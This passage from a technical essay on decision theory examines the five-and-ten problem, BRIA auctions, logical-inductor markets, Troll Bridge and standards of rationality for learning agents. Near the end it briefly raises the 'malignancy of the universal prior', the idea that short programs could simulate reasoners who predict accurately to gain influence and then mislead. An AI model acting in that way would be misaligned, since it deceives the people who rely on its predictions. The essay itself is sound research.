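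As in the auction, the pessimist has money at risk on what the agent does, so no refund protects it. But investors in this market take large risks even if they know exactly what each policy would bring, because a random draw determines whose policy the market evaluates. The proposal was therefore to choose policies this way and use ordinary conditional markets only to make the payments less erratic. Its proponent expected that the combination could be proved optimal but gave no proof. EXP3 is also designed to minimise regret, so it earns only about 0.25 in the Newcomb example, where a BRIA can earn 0.75.

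### What a BRIA may still do

The theorems about BRIAs concern averages over all days, so a BRIA can still make mistakes on rare but important days. An agent that estimates 1 every day, takes the 5 on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and takes the 10 on all other days is a BRIA. It never rejects any hypothesis, and its mistakes are too rare to affect the average.

The auction can produce this behaviour. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 5 and promises 1 on days that are powers of 2, and promises 0 on all other days. Each win costs it 0.5, but it receives an allowance of at least 0.69 between one power of 2 and the next. If ties are broken in its favour, it can win on every power of 2 forever. Garrabrant's density-zero exploration was designed to protect decisions on such sparse sets of days, and the BRIA criterion has no equivalent.

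A BRIA also makes a poor forecaster. Suppose that every day it must name the most it would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads. It learns to say 50 cents almost always, but it never stops testing hypotheses that recommend other prices, so it names every possible price infinitely often. A logical inductor's price for such a ticket would settle at 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also imply coherent beliefs.

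The criterion rules out very little in games between two BRIAs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for results that allow a wide range of outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee itself by sticking to one action, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting, and each gets 0.6 if both cooperate. Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current day's reward, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. But two BRIAs can also settle on defecting seven days out of eight and cooperating on the eighth, for an average reward of 0.25.

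The proof shows how an agent can meet the coverage requirement with unrepresentative tests. Both agents estimate 0.5 every day, and on most days they cooperate and test nothing. On a few days, one agent runs tests while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect, expect 1" then gets 0.2 per test, and the hypothesis "cooperate, expect 0.55" gets 0. Both records go to minus infinity, so the agent may keep rejecting both hypotheses. But the "cooperate" hypothesis was right about ordinary days, when cooperating brings 0.6. The agent does not have to count those days as tests, even though it cooperated as the hypothesis recommended.

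The 10 brings 1 every day the agent takes it, so even unrepresentative tests are enough to learn its value. Such tests can mislead the agent when an action's result depends on the day or on another player.

The outcome two BRIAs reach depends on how similar they are. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the copy defects whenever the agent does. This cooperation breaks down if one agent's hypotheses can recommend defecting on days when the other's do not, for example by using a detail that only one agent sees. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate.

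### Plans that take more than one day

A BRIA maximises only the current day's reward. If a blue box gives a high reward today but makes every box worse for the next 1,000 days, the agent still learns to take the blue box. For tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, a designer can avoid this by treating each complete plan as a single option, but an agent whose task never restarts needs a different method.

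On AXRP, Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The auction would pay each winner in instalments as the rewards arrived. He thinks this probably works but has not analysed it in detail. But a hypothesis with an excellent 100-day plan may lose the auction on day 50 to one that bids high and does something foolish. The first hypothesis has to bid less at the start to allow for this, so the agent may never begin the plan.

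The auction could instead sell control over a whole sequence of actions. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that auctions for bundles of decisions could help an agent optimise across them. The designer would then have to decide whether the owner of a plan must sell it to a higher bidder halfway through. If not, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy control for long stretches cheaply and use its steady income to keep out better ones, which would bring back something like the pessimist's advantage.

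Forced sales cause a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 units for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to the payoff. After the toss, another bidder can buy that right for slightly more than 10 if the coin landed heads, and decline to buy if it landed tails. The first bidder then gets about 10 for heads or 5 for tails, an average of 7.5, and would lose the auction to a bidder whose action is worth only 8. If several bidders competed after the toss, they would push the price for heads up towards 15, and the first bidder would get the full average of 10.

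*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds in this competition by giving every bidder a copy of itself. The winner pays the second-highest bid, which the copy keeps close to the highest. The best overall policy is then a Nash equilibrium among bidders that pursue only their own profit. This result assumes the bidders know what control is worth to them. The paper also gives algorithms for learning these values from experience, but what the bidders learn again depends on which actions they try.

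An auction can also pass payments back from each step to the one before. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) uses this method to coordinate agents built from language models. At each step, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If the first agent bids 2, and the second bids 5 and then earns a reward of 8 by finishing the task, each makes a profit of 3. The first agent earns money for a useful step without receiving the final reward. The method goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985 and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s.

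A new agent gets a fixed bid slightly above its competitors' bids, so it is certain to win the first auction it enters. Qi and colleagues also replace bankrupt agents with amended versions. On a set of questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5% correct. Without these replacements, which they call exploration, the average fell to 26%, so continued testing of new agents seems to matter in practice. Results varied a good deal between runs. On a mathematics test, the best run reached 57%, but the average was only 43.9%. A single agent without the other agents' restrictions scored 51.9%.

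A guarantee of winning one auction is much weaker than the guarantee in BRIA theory. A useful agent that fails its first test through bad luck may go bankrupt before it gets another, much as Rothschild's seller may give up on the better price after a few refusals. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, hypotheses never stop receiving allowances, so one that promises more than the agent expects always gets another chance.

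## Valuing untaken actions without relying on settled bets

A BRIA gives no estimate for an option it rejects. Other researchers have kept such estimates but tried to get them from something better than a ratio of market prices. To deal with the pessimist, such a proposal must either prevent a false estimate for the 10 or provide a way to find out that it is false.

### Separate prices for each action

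In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen changes the logical inductor (also called a Garrabrant inductor) so that each trader takes a possible action as an input. Each day the algorithm collects every trader's orders for each action and produces a separate set of prices for each one. The agent calculates its expected utility from each set and takes the action with the highest. Each trader then gains or loses money only on its orders for that action.

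The agent's estimate for the 10 is now an average of ordinary prices, so calculating it no longer involves dividing by a price near zero. But the pessimist can still bet that utility will be 0.5 when its input is the 5 and 0 when its input is the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the algorithm scores only the pessimist's orders for the 5, which are correct, and ignores its false orders for the 10. The pessimist would lose money only if the agent took the 10, so this design does not fix the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen considers it a natural baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals too.

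### Conditional probabilities as limits

If an agent takes the 10 with any positive probability, the correct expected utility conditional on taking it is 1. If the probability is 1%, taking the 10 contributes 0.01 × 1 to the agent's expected utility, and dividing by 0.01 gives 1. The result is the same if the probability is one in a billion. Jessica Taylor uses this fact in *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

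Taylor replaces the market with a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that returns whichever of two actions gives the agent the higher probability of winning. The agent's program consults the oracle, so the oracle's answers affect the probabilities it compares. Taylor therefore considers probability distributions over all the ways the oracle could answer. If every possible set of answers has positive probability, the agent takes each action with positive probability and every conditional probability is well defined.

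The actual oracle's behaviour must be a limit of such random cases, though it need not be random in this way itself. Its answers must be a limit of the correct answers about those cases. In the five-and-ten problem, the correct answer in every random case is the 10, so the limit is also the 10. Taylor proves that oracles meeting the full definition exist, and that the agent takes the 10 with every one of them.

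The random choices are hypothetical, like the slips in Selten's refinement of Nash equilibrium, so the agent never has to take a worse action to learn about it. However, the oracle is right by definition, so no observation could show that it is wrong. Taylor rules out the pessimist by assumption, which doesn't help a reasoner that has to learn its conditional probabilities from experience.

Taylor later found that the method can fail with three options. Suppose the options are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The oracle compares two options at a time, so Taylor splits the agent into two parts. The first part either takes the option worth 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two.

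The agent can settle on 0.5. In the random cases that define the limit, the part that moves first may be more likely to take the 0 when the other part would choose 1. If it takes the 0 in nine out of ten such cases, choosing 1 has an expected utility of 0.1, so the other part prefers 0.5. The part that moves first never actually takes the 0, but this "irrational threat" still affects the choice. Taylor suggests that an oracle able to give more than two answers could fix this, but considers it a serious problem for decisions made in several steps.

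### Judging an agent by its forecasts

In a framework proposed in 2018, an agent forecasts the utility of every action and usually takes the one with the highest forecast, but a small fraction of the time the environment picks an action for it at random. A good agent gets high utility and accurately forecasts the utility of the action taken, but its forecasts for the other actions are not checked.

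The agent starts with probabilities that accurately describe its own behaviour, and it sees an observation that may reveal whether the environment is about to pick at random. An agent that ignores the observation can use ordinary conditional probabilities. If the environment picks at random 1% of the time, the 10 is chosen with a probability of at least 0.5% and has a conditional expectation of 1, so the agent takes it.

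Ignoring the observation works in the five-and-ten problem, where it contains no other useful information. In other problems, the agent would discard information by ignoring it. But if the agent uses the observation and learns that its choice is not random this time, the actions it won't take have probability 0, and it needs some other way to value them. The framework makes this difficulty precise but does not resolve it.

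In the discussion of the framework, one participant called exploration a hack in this setting. Exploration makes sense in a repeated problem, where the agent can later use what it learns, but in a single decision it serves only to make the conditional probabilities defined. The participant thought that an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do, before it has finished thinking, should be enough to define them.

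### Counterfactual expectations as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski argues that researchers have focused too much on finding the correct way to work out what an untaken action would have led to. He compares the problem to probability theory, whose axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another but do not determine the correct probability of rain. Developing an idea of Eisenstat's, he treats counterfactual expectations as subjective in the same way and asks what constraints they must meet.

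In the most permissive version, the market's language contains a new kind of sentence, "if the agent took action B, A would happen". The main rule is that if such a sentence is true and the agent takes action B, then A happens. So if the agent takes the 10 and gets 1, the sentence "if the agent took the 10, it would get 0" is false. If the agent takes the 5, the rule doesn't determine whether that sentence is true.

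The permissive version does not force exploration, because of the danger of traps. The agent tries an action when what it may learn is worth the expected loss. Such an agent could take the 10 once to test a low estimate, if it cares enough about later days. Demski hopes to prove, but has not yet proved, that the fear of traps is the only obstacle to exploring enough for a sufficiently patient agent.

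A bet on a sentence about what the 10 would have brought stays in force when the agent takes the 5, so nobody gets a refund. This doesn't necessarily remove the pessimist's protection, because the deductive process never settles the bet. Its value therefore depends on what other traders will pay for it.

Demski uses Newcomb's problem to show the difficulty. The small box contains $1, and the large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave the small one behind. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes only the large box. Under the physical hypothesis, the agent's choice cannot affect what is already in the boxes. Under the logical hypothesis, the contents match the agent's choice.

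| Hypothesis | One box would bring | Both boxes would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10p dollars | 1 + 10p dollars |
| Logical | $10 | $1 |

Suppose p is 0.5 and traders who believe the physical hypothesis have most of the money, so the prices are $5 for one box and $6 for both. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a share in one box and sells a share in both. The agent takes one box and gets $10, so the trader gains $5 on the first share. The bet on both boxes stays open, whereas conditional contracts would have voided it and let the trader keep the $5. The rich traders learn that the large box was full and conclude that both boxes would have brought $11. The price of both boxes rises from $6 to $11, so the trader loses $5 on the second share, which cancels the gain on the first.

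The trader also breaks even if the agent takes both boxes. The logical hypothesis correctly predicts the result of every choice, but its supporters may never make a profit. Demski tried to show that they would eventually win and could not. A commenter pointed out that when two traders disagree about a sentence that is never settled, many prices between their valuations would balance the market, so the outcome may depend on how the price is chosen.

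In the five-and-ten problem, the pessimist can likewise keep the price of "the 10 would have brought 1" low after the agent takes the 5, so ending refunds is not enough to fix the problem. The permissive version fixes it only if the agent considers the 10 worth testing.

### A Dutch book against mismatched expectations

Demski rejects the permissive version because it lets an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differ from its conditional expectation, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. Eisenstat had favoured something like the permissive version for some time but came to accept this argument.

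Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is still working out its choice and assigns a 10% probability to taking the 10. Its conditional expectation for the 10 is 1, but its counterfactual expectation is 0.2. One unit of utility is worth a dollar, and U is the utility the agent gets from its choice, apart from any bets.

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a contract that pays U − 0.2 if it takes the 10 and nothing otherwise. The agent is betting on a future event, so it uses its conditional expectation. It values the contract at 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 cents and buys it for 6 cents.
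2. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 1 cent. The agent now compares its actions by their counterfactual expectations. If it takes the 5, the contract pays nothing. If it takes the 10, it expects the contract to pay 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. So it sells the contract whichever action it takes.
3. The agent has paid 6 cents and received 1 cent, and it no longer has the contract. It has lost 5 cents whatever it does.

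If the counterfactual expectation is higher, the bookmaker uses a contract that pays the opposite amount. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's probability and expectations. The agent learns nothing between the two offers that would justify changing its mind.

The argument assumes that buying the contract does not change the agent's choice. Demski suggests making the stakes small, which helps unless the agent is almost indifferent between its actions. A commenter objected that the loss is not certain for an agent that takes the 10 only through forced exploration. Such an agent may intend to take the 5 and sell the contract, but exploration may make it take the 10 and keep the contract, and the contract had value only because of such cases. Demski replied that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to agents that sometimes explore, and that here the theory advises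 a sure loss.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, and its followers typically take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The paper describes a single choice in which following the theory loses money on average, then extends it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

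### What the Dutch book shows about actions never taken

Demski's Dutch book requires the action to have positive probability. Otherwise the agent's conditional expectation may be undefined, and the agent would pay nothing for the contract anyway. If the probability is p, the agent will pay at most p times the difference between its two expectations. With a difference of 0.8, the bookmaker can make almost 40 cents if p is 50%, but less than 1 cent if p is 1%.

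*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of Demski's argument, already notes that a difference becomes easier to tolerate as the action becomes less likely. Its discussion includes an example in which an agent can go left for a utility of 0 or right for −10. A cosmic ray that scrambles its choice would lose it another 1,000. The agent would normally go left, so if it goes right, a cosmic ray almost certainly caused it to.

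The conditional expectation for going right is therefore about −1,010, while the counterfactual expectation is −10. Demski gives the cosmic ray a probability of one in a million and constructs a pair of bets that loses the agent 0.9 millionths of a unit. The classical standard counts any sure loss as a failure, but here the conditional expectation seems a poor estimate of what the agent would get by going right.

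The logical induction criterion is more lenient, since it only rules out unlimited profits. With prompt feedback, the daily prices of an action never taken have a finite sum. If the prices are 0.01/n² and the difference between the expectations stays at 0.8, the bookmaker can make at most about 1.3 cents in total. The Dutch book therefore does not force the two expectations to converge for an action the agent never takes. Demski expects them to converge when the action's probability stays above some fixed level, and perhaps whenever the probabilities have an infinite sum.

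A weaker version of the argument covers actions with probability 0. Suppose some other method, such as Taylor's, supplies a conditional expectation for the action. A bookmaker can pay the agent to accept a contract that looks bad by the agent's counterfactual expectation for that action. The agent would then rather take the action and pay to cancel the contract than take the action and keep it. This preference is strange, but the agent does not lose money, because it takes neither option and the bookmaker never recovers the payment.

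Even where the Dutch book applies, it shows only that the conditional and counterfactual expectations should match, not that either is accurate. In the market run by the pessimist, the conditional expectation for the 10 is 0.01. An agent with the correct counterfactual expectation of 1 could make the two match by lowering it to 0.01. Demski accepts that an agent that explores too little has no reason to trust its conditional expectations.

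### Troll Bridge step by step

The Dutch book seems to recommend using conditional expectations for every decision. Demski's reason not to is the troll's bridge. In the purely logical version in *Troll Bridge*, staying off the bridge brings 0 and crossing brings 10, unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and crossing brings −10. The agent looks for proofs of what each action brings and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. The argument against crossing goes as follows:

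1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings at least 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves two different utilities for crossing. It can also prove that the agent crosses, by working through the agent's program. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
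5. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. Arithmetic can prove this conditional statement.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent stays off the bridge.

An agent that acts only on proofs has a good excuse for not crossing, since it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. But it still reasons oddly, because it treats its choice as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent. The agent in the probabilistic version described earlier has no such excuse.

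A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent's refusal to cross, arguing that to cross, it would have to have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compared the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. The player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it would be insane. Otherwise, the player might reject a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player always rejects it.

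*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an earlier version of the example without the story, in which the safe action brings 5 and the other brings 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Spurious proofs can make an agent without the chicken rule take the 5, but *Troll Bridge* derives a proof against crossing even for agents with versions of the rule.

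### Expectations that match without being computed from each other

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski blocks the argument by separating conditional expectations from counterfactual ones. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it uses these to choose. In the case imagined in step 1, the proof that crossing brings −10 would lower the conditional expectation to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent could then cross without having proved anything favourable about crossing.

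Step 3 therefore no longer follows. Arithmetic need not be inconsistent, so the troll may leave the bridge alone and the agent may get 10. Without step 5, Löb's theorem does not apply and there is no proof that crossing brings −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing can then also be 10. A bookmaker has no difference to exploit, because the two expectations would differ only in a case that never occurs.

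If the agent calculated its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, both would fall to −10 in the imagined case and the argument against crossing would work again, so Demski wants the two to match in fact but come from different sources.

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because its counterfactual expectation differs from its conditional one. Demski answers that an agent using conditional expectations doesn't cross, and this troll punishes everyone who decides differently from that agent. Nobody could cross safely, so staying off the bridge would no longer be a mistake.

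A commenter proposed a more troubling troll, which blows up the bridge if whatever system the agent uses to reason about counterfactuals is inconsistent. If that system is similar enough to arithmetic, the six steps work inside it too. Demski replied that his system would have too few logical rules for this, but he conceded that a system without built-in logic would be vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in something like arithmetic. His approach permits an agent to cross, but he has no proposal for ruling out the argument against crossing as irrational.

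### What Demski has not constructed

Demski regards the problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled apart from the mathematics, but says he has "not yet concretely constructed any way out". He wants a restrictive version of the subjective theory whose constraints make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge when feedback is good. The constraints must not make counterfactual expectations follow every proof, or the agent would again refuse to cross. He has not found constraints that meet both requirements.

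Demski also considers a new kind of conditional contract, sold as a single unit that traders can't take apart. Traders build the ordinary kind from separate shares, so a proof that crossing brings a bad result forces the conditional price down to 0. With the single unit, a trader who knows the proof could profit from a high price only if the agent crossed and the result was bad. He admits that this "sounds like a huge hack".

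The new contract would not fix the five-and-ten problem by itself. A contract on the 10 would still be void when the agent takes the 5, so the pessimist could hold down its price. The new design would also seem to disable Eisenstat's repair, in which a proof that the 10 brings 1 forces the price up, because the change that protects the agent from a harmful proof about the bridge would also keep it from benefiting from this useful one. Demski thinks the design would probably still need the chicken rule, and that a bad initial distribution of money among the traders could bring back the argument against crossing.

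A person could also tell the agent when its expectations for untaken actions look wrong. This feedback could correct the agent's estimate for the 10 even if the agent never took it. Demski notes that people could comment on only a few of an agent's expectations and are not very good at giving numerical rewards. The correction would also be only as good as the person's own beliefs, as with the mentor described earlier.

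### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In 2023 Demski described FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, which draws largely on ideas from Garrabrant and Eisenstat. FixDT does not treat actions as a separate category. The agent has a hypothesis about how the world would respond to each set of probabilities it might adopt. It chooses the set with the highest expected utility among those that would prove correct if adopted.

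Suppose a machine takes the 10 with the probability that the agent assigns to taking the 10, and takes the 5 otherwise. If the agent is certain of the 5, the machine takes the 5 and the agent's expected utility is 0.5, while certainty of the 10 leads the machine to take the 10 and gives the agent an expected utility of 1. Either belief would prove correct, so the agent chooses the one with higher expected utility, certainty of the 10. The agent evaluates taking the 10 while believing that it will take the 10, so it never conditions on an event with a probability near zero.

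This fixes the problem if the agent already knows how the machine works, but the agent may not be able to learn how it works. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the machine taking the 10. The correct hypothesis is that the machine takes the 10 with probability p, and a false one is that it does so with probability p/2. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, it expects the machine to take the 10 with probability 0.75p. This equals p only when p is 0, so the agent becomes certain that the machine will take the 5. The machine does take the 5, and because both hypotheses predicted this, the false one loses no weight.

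Demski argues that an agent can learn some self-fulfilling beliefs but not others. If the machine takes the 10 whenever p is above 75%, an agent that sets p at 90% will see the 10 taken every time, so hypotheses that push p higher gain weight. When the world instead pushes probabilities away from a self-fulfilling belief, hypotheses that favour that belief lose weight, even if adopting it would bring the best result.

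Demski compares the survival of the false hypothesis to the problem of untaken actions in decision markets. He names Oesterheld's BRIA approach as perhaps the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

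## Whether agents with such beliefs count as rational

If the pessimist sets the prices in its market, the agent that takes the 5 forever expects 0.5 from the 5 and 0.01 from the 10. Such an agent meets some common standards of rationality and fails others.

### Four standards for one agent

| Standard | Does the agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No trader can exploit its beliefs | Yes | Contracts on the 10 are void, and contracts on the 5 have the right price |
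| Its choice is the best one by its own beliefs | Yes | It expects more from the 5 than from the 10 |
| Its beliefs fit its evidence | Yes for what it has observed, arguably not for what it can prove | It has never seen what the 10 brings, but this follows from the rules of the problem |
| It gets as much value as it could have | No | It gets $5 a day instead of $10 |

After 1,000 days the agent has $5,000 and could have had $10,000. In a Dutch book, the bookmaker gains whatever the bettor loses, but here nobody gained the $5,000 the agent missed out on. The market's forecast that the agent will earn $5 each day is correct, so traders can't profit by betting against it.

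Someone outside the market could profit from the agent's mistake. Suppose a neighbour offers the agent $6 a day for the right to choose on its behalf. The agent expects only $5 from its own choice, so it accepts, and the neighbour takes the $10 and keeps $4. The logical induction criterion does not count this kind of profit, because traders can only buy and sell shares. In the BRIA auction, a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 can make this profit and correct the mistake.

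The agent chooses the best action by its own beliefs, but it would pass this test with any beliefs, since it always takes the action with the higher expectation. The test also depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. This agent cares only about the current day, whereas a patient agent with similar beliefs might take the 10 once to learn the result.

An agent that takes the 5 every day for a thousand days, getting a utility of 0.5 each time, observes nothing that conflicts with any estimate for the 10. If only observations count as evidence, then even expecting almost nothing from the 10 is consistent with its evidence. But the deductive process can prove that utility is the amount divided by 10, and a person who knew this and still expected almost nothing would be ignoring what they knew. In the game of going left or right, an agent that cannot prove what it would get by going left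 has no such knowledge to ignore.

Stuart Russell and others proposed a standard called bounded optimality, under which a program is rational if no other program in some limited set would do better. The agent fails this standard because a one-line program that always takes the 10 gets twice as much as the agent does. That program has no beliefs, so an agent can do as well as possible without meeting any standard for beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who has to work out which program is best.

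### Whether a void bet can be wrong

One defence of the agent is that its beliefs are fine and only its decision rule is at fault. Garrabrant and colleagues say their criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning about logical facts". It is a standard for beliefs, and they never offered it as a guide to action. On this view, the agent errs by comparing 0.5 with 0.01 as if bets had tested both numbers.

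De Finetti's account of conditional probability supports this defence. He took a person's probability for A given B to be the price at which they would trade a bet on A that is called off if B is false. A called-off bet has no result that could show the price was too high or too low. De Finetti also treated a probability as a person's own valuation, which can be incoherent but cannot be a wrong guess at a hidden true probability. An agent that never takes the 10 would then have no false belief about what happens if it does.

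However, people often criticise beliefs that nobody will ever test directly. Someone who never flies because they think most planes crash is making a mistake, because they are ignoring the evidence of other people's flights. This is true even though every bet on what would happen to them on a plane is void. The agent in the five-and-ten problem similarly ignores the rule that links the amount to the utility. It also relies on its estimate for the 10 every day when it chooses, so it can't treat that estimate as just the price of a bet that will never settle.

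Garrabrant and colleagues list goals for good reasoning that go beyond their criterion. One is that a reasoner should not have extreme beliefs about mathematical facts without a proof. Another is that its conditional probabilities should approximately obey Bayes' theorem and meet the other goals on the list. Together, these goals count against an unsupported conditional expectation of 0.01. But an estimate of 0.4 is not extreme, and it would still lead the agent to take the 5.

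### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The agent's estimate for the 10 comes from a ratio of two prices, and some philosophers deny that conditional probability is a ratio at all. The standard formula, which Andrey Kolmogorov included in his 1933 account of probability, divides P(A and B) by P(B), so it is undefined when P(B) is zero. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that philosophers have typically treated this formula as a definition or analysis of conditional probability.

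*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) argues that the ratio formula for conditional probability leaves out probabilities that clearly exist. Suppose you learn that a die has landed on an odd number, so you give probability 0 to an even number. The probability that it landed on an even number, given that it did, should still be 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Or suppose an infinitely fine dart is equally likely to hit any point between 0 and 1. Given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the chance that it hit 1/4 seems to be one half, although the chance of hitting either point was zero.

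Hájek also discusses the view, held by several philosophers, that someone who is still deciding need not, or even cannot, assign probabilities to their options. If probabilities are betting prices, it is unclear what price the person could set for a bet on their own action. They can make the bet come out either way, so its fair price should collapse to 0 or 1. But they still need to know how likely a good result is given each option. A logical inductor does assign prices to the agent's actions, and the price of taking the 10 collapses to almost 0.

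Hájek's solution is to start from conditional probabilities. An ordinary probability is then a probability conditional on something that is certain to be true. The old formula remains as a constraint, the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

This approach would make the agent's estimate for the 10 well defined whatever the price of taking the 10, but in most cases it would not constrain the estimate. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, points out that if P(B) is zero, the multiplication rule reduces to 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A given B).

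In the pessimist's market, the price of taking the 10 is slightly above zero, so even on Hájek's view the conditional probability must equal the ratio of the joint price to that price. But the agent can start with any conditional probability and set the joint price to match. Small errors in the joint price then no longer turn into large errors in the estimate. Demski's idea of selling a conditional contract as a single unit is similar. Neither change would stop the pessimist from holding the estimate at 0.01.

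Myrvold also doubts that intuition can supply the missing values. In one example, a point picked at random on the earth's surface lies on the circle that passes through Greenwich and both poles, and the problem is to say how likely it is to be closer to the equator than to a pole. Two answers seem right. One is 50%, because half of the circle is closer to the equator. The other is 71%, because about 71% of the earth's surface is closer to the equator and every point lies on some circle of this kind. Myrvold concludes that the problem as stated has no answer, and that anyone who wants one must add an assumption.

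Even a detailed model can leave such a probability completely open. Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, give an example that we can restate with two theories and three tests. The experts are certain of the following:

- The heat test is positive exactly when theory P is true.
- The light test is positive exactly when theory F is true.
- The joint test is positive exactly when both theories are true.

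Suppose the heat and light tests are positive but the joint test is negative. At least one expert must be wrong, but the model gave each expert zero probability of being wrong. If only the expert on the joint test is wrong, theory P is true, and if only the expert on the heat test is wrong, it is false. Under the axioms that treat conditional probability as basic, the probability of theory P given these results can be anything from 0 to 1, even if the model also specifies which quantities are independent.

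Wheeler and Cozman suggest that a range of probabilities may then fully state what someone believes. If the agent's estimate for the 10 were the whole range from 0 to 1, its beliefs would no longer clearly favour the 5, but they would not favour the 10 either. An agent that judged each option by its worst possible result would still take the 5 forever.

Treating conditional probability as basic does constrain the estimate when an action's result is necessary. Hájek holds that a necessary truth has probability 1 given any condition. Suppose that in every world the agent considers possible, utility is the amount taken divided by 10. Then the probability of getting a utility of 1 given that the agent takes the 10 is 1, even if the probability of taking the 10 is zero. This approach is similar to Eisenstat's repair, and neither helps an agent that has to learn from experience.

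It also works only while taking the 10 still counts as possible, because Wheeler and Cozman's axioms do not define probabilities conditional on an impossible event. The agent is a fixed program, so once the deductive process has proved that the agent takes the 5, taking the 10 is as impossible as a false sum being true.

### Whether rationality requires testing

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that a rational agent must test its options, and that having beliefs nobody can exploit isn't enough. On this view, the agent fails because it never tests the hypothesis that predicts a higher reward. The best argument for the view is that this criticism doesn't assume any fact about what taking the 10 would have brought. It answers de Finetti's defenders because it doesn't depend on whether a void bet can be wrong.

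One reply is that this standard applies to conduct and leaves open whether the agent's beliefs are irrational. An astronomer may have views about what would happen if the moon vanished, and nobody calls them irrational just because she cannot test them. Perhaps the agent has permissible beliefs but bad habits of inquiry. I think this is partly right, but an agent that relies on a belief every day and could easily test it has less excuse than the astronomer for leaving it untested.

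The standard also applies only in the long run. An agent that takes the 5 for a million days before it runs its first test can still be a BRIA, so no single day's choice violates the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this kind of limit, arguing that no theory of bounded rationality could determine what odds we should accept on a particular unproved conjecture.

Requiring tests is harder to defend when a test can do lasting damage. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* points out that BRIA theory covers only decisions made by looking one step ahead. The theory can therefore require an agent to test a trap without counting the harm on later days. A standard for decisions with lasting effects would need a rule for when an agent may refuse a test, which BRIA theory lacks.

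### Whether the starting wealth is at fault

Someone who has only ever spent five-dollar notes can guess, without testing it, that a ten-dollar note buys more, because a simple rule about money fits everything they have seen. A sensible agent would generalise in the same way, so one can argue that the mistake was giving the pessimist so much money at the start.

The designer could instead halve a trader's starting money for each extra bit in its program. The rival's program needs only one formula, that utility is the amount divided by 10, while the pessimist's needs separate instructions for the 5 and the 10. If those instructions make the pessimist's program three bits longer, it starts with an eighth of its rival's money. In the simplified market, the conditional expectation for the 10 is then 8/9, or about 0.89, so the agent takes the 10 on the first day and the pessimist loses all its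 money.

But the true rule is not always simpler than the false one. In the game of going left or right, "left always wins" is no simpler than "left always loses". If traders who follow these two rules have equal wealth, the estimate for going left is 0.5, the same as the correct estimate for going right. If the traders who predict a loss have slightly more, the agent may never go left. As with AIXI's prior, designers have no agreed definition of a natural starting point.

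Favouring short programs could also give money to harmful traders. In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat gives "the malignancy of the universal prior" as part of the reason to take worst-case examples seriously. The worry is that some short programs simulate reasoners who predict accurately to gain influence over whoever relies on the prior, then mislead them when it matters.

The logical induction criterion permits the pessimist's starting wealth. Anyone who blames that starting wealth must therefore accept that the criterion is too weak as a standard of rationality, because a rule about how traders should start would be an additional requirement, just as a rule about testing would be.

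### When ignorance is reasonable

Even an agent that generalises well will miss some opportunities. The universe could contain an exception to the laws of physics that rewards one person for diving into a sewer. That person would probably never find out, and it would be strange to call them irrational for staying out of sewers.

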